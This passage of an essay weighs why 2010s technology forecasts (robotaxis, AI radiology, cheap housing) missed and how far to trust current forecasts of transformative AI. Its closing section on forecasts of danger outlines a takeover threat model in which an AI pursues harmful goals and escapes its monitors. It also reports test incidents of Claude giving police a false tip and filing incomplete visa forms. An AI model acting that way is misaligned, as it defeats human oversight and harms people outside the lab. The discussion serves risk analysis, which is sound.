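Hinton treated the demand for scans as fixed, and Diamandis did the same with the demand for living space. Growing demand makes lower spending or fewer workers less likely, but it makes wide use more likely, so it can't explain why robotaxis spread slowly.

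### Missing dates and measures

ICON gave no date for its plan for a $4,000 printed house. Leaving out the date doesn't make a forecast less accurate, but it deprives the forecaster of feedback. Setting dates doesn't cure overconfidence on its own, since Musk repeatedly set them and missed them.

### Brooks's seven errors

In September 2017, Brooks published an essay listing seven errors in predictions about AI. He was mainly attacking fears of superintelligent machines and mass unemployment, but most of the errors also apply to forecasts of cheap services.

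| Error | What it means | A forecast it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run | Robotaxis by 2020 |
| Imagining magic | People see no limits in a technology that does not exist yet | Surgery at a cost approaching zero |
| Performance versus competence | One impressive result seems to imply the related skills a person would have | Hinton on radiologists |
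| Suitcase words | A word such as "read" or "learn" covers many abilities, and the machine has one of them | Ferreira's software that can "semi-read your mind" |
| Exponentials | People extend a steep curve without asking what could stop it | Diamandis's falling prices |
| Hollywood scenarios | People change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it was | Long commutes with no extra demand for space |
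| Speed of deployment | People expect hardware to spread like software | Zimmer on the end of car ownership |

The first error is to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones, a tendency known as Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara. Brooks illustrates it with GPS, which the American military built to place bombs accurately and nearly cancelled several times. The military did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Farmers, airlines and runners now depend on it in ways its designers never considered.

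Brooks's warning about the seventh error has held up best. He pointed out that many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040. He also described factories running equipment on software from 1990, because replacing something that works is expensive and risky.

Other parts of the essay have aged badly. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and an ordinary chatbot can answer his Frisbee questions. He also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" with no law behind it to predict further gains, but it has improved steadily in the nine years since. His warning against inferring competence from performance was right about the narrow systems of 2017 but is much less reliable for general models.

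### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after seeing similar projects run late. Planners think through the steps of the job, which the two psychologists called the internal approach. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

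Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied the planning fallacy in students writing their final-year theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished later than predicted. People generally knew that such predictions are usually too optimistic but still trusted their latest one. They did not underestimate other people's completion times in the same way.

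The remedy is the *outside view*, which means asking how long similar projects took before looking at the details of this one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) refers to Daniel Kahneman's experience with a team writing a school curriculum. The team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. One member, an expert on curricula, made the same hopeful guess as everyone else and only afterwards recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

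Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and finds the average outcome. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate and moves it toward the average, depending on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past:

corrected estimate = average + r × (intuitive estimate − average)

Here *r* runs from 0, when intuition is worthless, to 1, when it is perfect. Suppose someone in 2016 expected robotaxis to be common within five years. If we use Brooks's 20 years as the class average and guess that *r* is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.3 × (5 − 20) = 15.5 years, or about 2032. In hindsight that looks much more sensible than 2021, though both inputs are debatable.

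Kahneman and Tversky saw that choosing a reference class can be difficult. A broad class gives better statistics but may include cases that have little in common with the one being forecast, and something truly new may have no reference class. The experts who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem took the outside view and were wrong because their reference class contained only human mathematicians.

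Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) report in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* that the British government requires transport planners to add a percentage to their cost estimates, based on how far similar projects overran. For a road project, the addition is 15% if the funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun and 32% if the funder accepts only a 20% chance. Nobody collected comparable records of AI products in 2016.

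### Bad luck and regulation

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues sort forecasting errors into honest delusion, deliberate deception and bad luck. Managers usually blame bad luck, and the 2020s had plenty of shocks they could point to, including a pandemic and a doubling of mortgage rates.

Luck explains little of the record on self-driving cars, because Musk's two forecasts in the tally came due in December 2017 and September 2019, before the pandemic. Chance events should also help some forecasts and hurt others. The pandemic increased remote work more than headsets had, and higher mortgage rates made homes less affordable but probably held sale prices down.

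Brooks gives the example of Blue Origin, a rocket company that was planning to expand its tourist flights but in January 2026 paused them for two years to concentrate on taking people to the Moon. He says such events happen all the time and usually cause delays. If so, forecasters should add time for them, which taking the outside view does automatically.

Regulation deserves more weight, though its effect varies by field. Washington, D.C.'s transport department was still working toward recommendations on driverless cars in April 2026, according to its *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026). Jeff Farrah asked the Senate on the industry's behalf for a single federal framework (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). An analyst cited by Axios thinks Tesla may need until 2027 to get its California permits.

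But strict rules could not have been the main cause of a delay that Tesla's own engineers expected. Texas let companies run driverless cars without a special permit from 2017, and Tesla still put an employee in the passenger seat when it started there in 2025. flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile but detailed timeline, quotes a California memo about a March 2021 call. According to the memo, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said that a tweet of Musk's "does not match engineering reality".

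The case is stronger in medicine and housing. Gans points to the approval a company needs when it retrains a diagnostic model, in addition to Medicare's payment rule. Many towns forbid the cheap factory-built homes that already exist. World Economic Forum (2025) lists technological, regulatory and operational obstacles to self-driving cars and concludes that forecasts of their arrival "have tended to be overly optimistic".

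### Forecasts that raise money

A bold date can be valuable whether or not it is accurate. The columnist Liam Denning (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2025) estimated that Tesla's car business was worth roughly $50 per share, or 15% of the share price. Expectations about self-driving accounted for much of the rest. A chief executive who announced a cautious date might have cost shareholders a lot of money.

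Transport planning offers better evidence that incentives matter. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues report that cost overruns are about twice as large on railways as on roads. Rail forecasts also overstate passenger numbers by around 100%, while road forecasts show no such bias. Rail promoters compete for limited grants, so they gain by making a project look good. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, people named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road planners also get more practice, though, because roads are more common.

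In the tally of 36 claims, the people selling the product they were forecasting (Musk, Zimmer, Kalanick, the carmakers, Verb, Ferreira and Thrun) missed nine of their 11 decided claims, compared with two of 12 for everyone else. That comparison is unfair because the second group includes Diamandis, whose deadline was too distant for him to have missed it yet. If his deadline had been ten years, that group would have missed 11 of 21. Sellers still look worse, but much of the original gap came from their short deadlines.

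Superforecasters with no financial stake also made large errors. They were too cautious about AI and too optimistic about carbon capture. The type of technology, digital or physical, predicts the direction of the error at least as well as the forecaster's financial stake does.

Financial interest is also hard to separate from honest optimism, because it can produce that optimism. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered sports fans large rewards for accurate predictions. The fans still picked their own teams to win far more often than neutral people picked those teams, and most of the evidence suggested they believed their predictions. A founder who has staked a career on a product may be just as sincere.

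Musk's record also shows that a forecaster's accuracy can change while his financial interest stays the same. The New York Times found 602 dated business goals in 15 years of his posts and public comments. About 19% were met on time and about 35% were met late or never, according to NDTV. The Daily Beast, reporting the same analysis, says he met nearly three-quarters of his 2015 goals but fewer than half on schedule by 2020. Musk had a large stake in his companies throughout, so something else must have changed, perhaps how ambitious the goals were.

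### Habits found with hindsight

These explanations come from a small, uneven sample of 36 claims, of which 16 came from one essay and 14 were about transport. Many of the claims also rest on the same assumption about AI, so an error in that assumption could account for several misses.

The habits are also easy to find once a forecast has failed. Suppose each of seven habits independently had a 40% chance of seeming to fit any forecast. At least one would then seem to fit 97% of forecasts (1 − 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.97). Brooks wrote that he can always find two, three or four of his errors in a pundit's argument. He meant this as a criticism of pundits, but it is also a weakness of his list, because errors that turn up in every argument can't be used to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

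Some of these habits would have improved other forecasts. For example, people who inferred general competence from AI's success on competition problems in 2024 correctly assumed that it would soon do research mathematics.

A fairer test would use a large set of old forecasts, including dull ones that came true. Judges who did not know the outcomes would mark which habits each forecast showed, and a statistician would check whether forecasts with those habits failed more often. The rule about prices needs no such test because it is arithmetic.

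## How much weight to give today's forecasts of transformative AI

Several heads of leading AI companies now make bolder forecasts than Diamandis did in 2016. They expect *transformative AI*, AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, and some think it is only a few years away. The record of the 2010s is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of how soon people will use a technology and how much money it will save them, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

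### The current forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the fullest of these forecasts, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He thought "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He predicted that it would then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was less confident that AI would reduce inequality or speed up economic growth, because he expected people to obstruct progress more in those areas. In January 2025 he projected that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

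Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes closest to repeating Diamandis. He wrote in June 2025 that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity, but gave no date. In January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence and a "glorious future" (quoted in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, 2025). Musk told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years.

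Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecasts *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. By October he said two to three years, which moved the far end of his range from 2031 to 2029 in six months. He also expects AGI to have ten times the effect of the industrial revolution, ten times as fast. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates.

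Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional work such as new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In November 2026 he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His date has been unusually stable. In 2011 he blogged that he expected human-level AI around 2028.

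AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the following decade than the industrial revolution did.

| Forecaster | Capability | Deployment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI, perhaps by 2026 | Decades of medical progress within 5 to 10 years of that | No direct claim, though he expects healthcare programmes to become easier to fund |
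| Altman | Superintelligence, no date | Implied | Intelligence costs little more than electricity, no date |
| Musk | Robots better than the best surgeons by about 2030 | Work optional between 2035 and 2045 | Implied |
| Hassabis | AGI by late 2028 to late 2029 | A century of change in a decade | None |
| Legg | Minimal AGI by 2028 | None | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that does AI research better than people, in 2027 | Effects larger than the industrial revolution's by 2035 | None |

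Most of the dates in these forecasts are for capabilities, and only Altman makes a plain claim about prices. Readers who take the others to promise lower bills are making that inference themselves. DeepMind seems to doubt that the gains will spread by themselves. The institute it launched in September 2026 will study how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

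### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is the easiest of these forecasts to check because it is full of numbers. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, automates all its programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought it might also take much longer.

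In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65 when they averaged by category, which they did because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gave 0.75. In July they added that, with newer data, the pace was nearer 0.75.

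The scenario's final year runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the same events would happen 32 to 49 months after publication (21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 and 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49), between December 2027 and May 2029. At 0.75 times the pace, they would happen between August 2027 and November 2028. The authors expected later dates than these because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

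Some individual predictions did much worse than the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast for OpenAI's annual revenue was closer, at $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that AI agents that book trips and order food would struggle to attract users while coding agents changed programmers' work. But it put the leading company three to nine months ahead, and the top American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other.

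The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depend on judgement. Measured by the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the group's original graph, which contained a mistake, or the corrected version. The predictions for 2025 were also the easy ones. Even so, progress at two-thirds or three-quarters of the forecast pace is a far smaller error than the robotaxi forecasters made, some of whom were off by a factor of a hundred or more.

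Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, a practice that would have prevented many of the arguments about Waymo.

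### Reasons to discount

Altman's price claim extends Diamandis's claim about diagnosis to all thinking, and the same objection applies. Cheaper thinking lowers a price only by the share that pays for thinking. In a 2021 essay, Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education and food halving in price every two years. Five and a half years of that would have made them about 85% cheaper by the autumn of 2026, but all three became more expensive. He didn't present this as a forecast, so it doesn't count as a miss.

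Most of these forecasters also gain from being believed. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October 2025. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. But Kokotajlo and Lifland have no AI product to sell, and their dates are as early as the chief executives'. A financial stake may make a forecaster more confident, but it can't fully explain the short timelines.

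The best argument for discounting today's forecasts is that AI's abilities are still slow to turn into finished results. Coding is the most favourable case, because programmers adopted AI early and can test its work. Yet researchers found in 2026 that coding agents produced more code but not more shipped software, because people still had to review the code, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). People also still exaggerate what demonstrations show. After Google announced that its agents had built an operating system for $916, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) that outsiders should evaluate such claims.

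Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put this argument in its strongest form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), because they accept most of the optimists' premises about the technology. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They therefore want researchers to work out whether drug testing itself could safely become faster.

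They describe company leaders as often ignoring such obstacles, which is unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses slow experiments, scarce data, regulation and public distrust at length. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could complete the whole process in about the same time.

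The two sides therefore disagree about how much shorter trials can get, which limits how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, six of them in trials and approval. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up the steps that take up at least nine-tenths of that time. Amodei adds that AI could develop many drugs at once, which would increase the number of new treatments but would not make the first ones arrive sooner.

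Isomorphic Labs is an early test of Amodei's forecast. DeepMind spun it off in 2021 to develop drugs using DeepMind's breakthroughs in predicting the shapes of proteins. In October 2026 it was still preparing to apply for its first human trial. Five years is a normal time for a drug company to reach that stage, but Amodei's forecast requires much faster progress. He would reply that the forecast applies only once powerful AI exists.

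### Where the comparison with the 2010s fails

Each AI system of 2016 did one kind of task, whereas today's models write essays, code and proofs and are still spreading into new subjects. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to many smaller problems, some from a 16-year-old working on a laptop.

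However, people still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do AI research from start to finish, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work that people pay for, such as running a clinic or choosing what to build, is open-ended. Current models have more general abilities than the narrow systems of 2016, so today's forecasts deserve more trust, but not full confidence that AI will do "almost all tasks".

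Forecasters in the surveys and tournaments of 2016 to 2022 underestimated AI progress in mathematics and language, but forecasts since then seem to have missed in both directions. Participants in an AI Digest survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. On January 14, 2026, when the best model could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that this figure would reach 24 hours by December. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66 hours, but ten months remained in the forecast period. Errors in both directions are a reason to give forecasts wider ranges, not later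 dates.

Software can spread faster than cars. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $500 million in September 2025 and $2.5 billion by the following spring. That is a fivefold rise in about seven months, whereas Waymo gave between three and four times as many rides in 2025 as in 2024. But rising revenue doesn't show that customers are producing more, as the study of shipped software illustrates. Fast growth can also disappoint investors. In October 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

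### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important difference from the 2010s is that AI now does a growing share of AI research, whereas robotaxis did not help to design better robotaxis. If AI made that research much faster, past rates of progress would be a poor guide to future progress.

METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which matches 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure, although it had been behind the scenario on most others.

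The result surprised them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that an AI able to outperform a company's best human researchers would arrive by the end of 2028. They all now think that such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

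This evidence should move a reader's estimate too, but by less than it moved the forecasters'. It describes one company, and METR's figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. Across METR's range, the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 (1.3^0.8) to 2.4 (3^0.8). The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors in their modelling, and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

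Faster research inside a laboratory also doesn't automatically speed up what happens outside it. AI could write the paperwork for a drug trial or help a town assess building plans, which might shorten the delays that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. So far, the evidence for acceleration comes from inside AI companies, which own their computers, hire people enthusiastic about AI and can change how they work without anyone's permission.

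### Choosing the past cases

How much the record of the 2010s should count depends on whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies, and the main schools of thought disagree about that. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. These changed the world, but people and institutions controlled them and took decades to absorb them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think no earlier technology is a good guide, because none could take over the work of inventing its successor. The magazine Prospect called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay important but much less hyped than forecasts like Kokotajlo's, and the same difference in attention skews any list of famous predictions.

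Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions because the groups disagree about how the world works as well as about dates. It is more useful to ask where each comparison fits. Robotaxis, hospitals and house-building still face the obstacles they faced in 2016, so old forecasts about them remain a good reference class. For forecasts of what a model will be able to do next year, recent forecasts of the same kind are a better reference class.

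The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, published 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a score of 57% with half credit for partial hits. On the same basis, the claims from the 2010s that have come true or reached their dates score 28% (1 met, 11 partly met and 11 missed). The comparison favours the report's forecasters, who looked only a year ahead, chose their own questions and graded their own forecasts. Their record is still evidence that forecasts about AI are not generally worthless.

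### Why abundance is less likely than capability

An abundance forecast needs a chain of events. Suppose someone gives AI an 80% chance of being able to do a job by a certain date. If it can, that person sees a 40% chance that it will be in wide use by then, and if it is widely used, a 30% chance that customers will pay much less as a result. The chance of cheap services by that date is:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096, or about 10%

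Each later number is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened, so the calculation does not treat the steps as unrelated. In eight out of ten imagined futures, the machine works. In about three of those eight, people use it widely, and in about one of those three, prices fall a lot. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show which arguments matter. Becoming certain that the machine will work would raise the result from 10% to only 12%, while doubling the chance of wide use would raise it to 19%. Most public argument about AI concerns the first number, although raising it has the least effect on the result here.

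People who bet on AI also consider both when the technology will arrive and how long adoption will take. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A commenter combined this with the forecaster's estimate of adoption time and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030.

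On Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. Like Hinton's advice about radiologists, this treats a prediction as certain and ignores the consequences of being wrong. Someone who stops saving may be poor in old age if abundance doesn't arrive, which is worse than having given up some spending money needlessly. It makes sense to keep saving whether the chance of abundance is 10% or 50%.

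### Learning from related misses

The record can also change the probabilities themselves. Suppose someone in 2016 had no strong view about how often such claims come true. Statisticians often express a belief like this as a Beta distribution, whose two numbers act like counts of imagined past successes and failures. Beta(2,2) is the belief of someone who has seen two claims succeed and two fail. Their best guess is 50%, but new results can easily change it.

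Ten claims then fall due and one comes true. The person adds the real results to the imaginary ones, making three successes in 14 cases:

(2 + 1) / (4 + 10) = 3/14 ≈ 0.21

The estimate drops from 50% to 21%. But this treats the ten claims as ten separate tests, and they may not be. If all of them assumed that AI would soon cope with the messy physical world, one wrong assumption could sink nine claims at once. The person might therefore decide that ten related claims contain only as much information as three unrelated ones. The success rate is still one in ten, so three claims count as 0.3 of a success and 2.7 failures:

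(2 + 0.3) / (4 + 3) = 2.3/7 ≈ 0.33

If the ten claims count as three, the person has learned less, and the estimate falls only to 33%. Counting them as three assumes a correlation of about 0.26 between any two claims, by the usual formula that *n* claims with correlation ρ are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but forecasts that share an author, or a date and a technology, must be correlated to some degree.

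The 23 decided claims from the 2010s lead to similar estimates. With half credit for each "partly met", the estimate is (2 + 6.5) / (4 + 23), or 31%, and it rises to 36% if the 23 claims count as seven. How partial successes are scored matters more. The estimate is 11% if they all count as failures and 52% if they all count as successes. These figures are probably too low for forecasts in general, since the sample consists of famous promises with early dates.

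A person who has updated in this way could replace the 40% for wide use in the chain with 31%, which would lower the chance of cheap services from 10% to about 7%. They should not also multiply the final answer by 31%, because that would count the same past failures twice.

### Forecasts of danger

Some people forecast disaster from the same technology. According to Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), Jacob Coxon warned when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha thinks that utopian hype and panic about rogue machines both depend on misleading metaphors. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that some of the industry's harshest critics share its assumption that capability alone decides what happens. This might suggest discounting both kinds of forecast equally.

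The same reduction doesn't apply to every danger, because some need far fewer steps. Lifland and colleagues worry about what could happen inside a single company. They think companies are not on track to make an AI researcher with reliably safe goals, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training method. None of this depends on a hospital buying a robot or a fare falling, so the calculation would leave out the 40% and the 30% that reduced an 80% chance of capability to a 10% chance of cheap services.

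Instead, the AI would have to pursue harmful goals, escape the people monitoring it and be able to do great damage in the physical world. Each step needs its own probability, and forecasts of cheap taxis provide almost no evidence about any of them. Some of the obstacles that delayed driverless taxis would matter less, though, because an AI could break into a computer system without the permits and willing passengers that Waymo needs.

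Events in 2026 support a small part of this argument. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic reported that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website. These incidents happened during the company's own tests and internal use, so AI can affect people outside the company without any customer adopting it. The harm was minor, and the incidents are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

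Forecasts of mass unemployment are different, because employers would have to adopt AI widely. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This estimate covers only what AI will be able to do, so readers who infer job losses from it should apply the same discount for slow adoption as they would to forecasts of cheap services.

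The consequences of a wrong forecast also differ from one decision to another. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%, so someone who lowers their estimate from 50% to 10% should still take it. The same reduction would ruin a business plan that depended on AI making its services nearly free.
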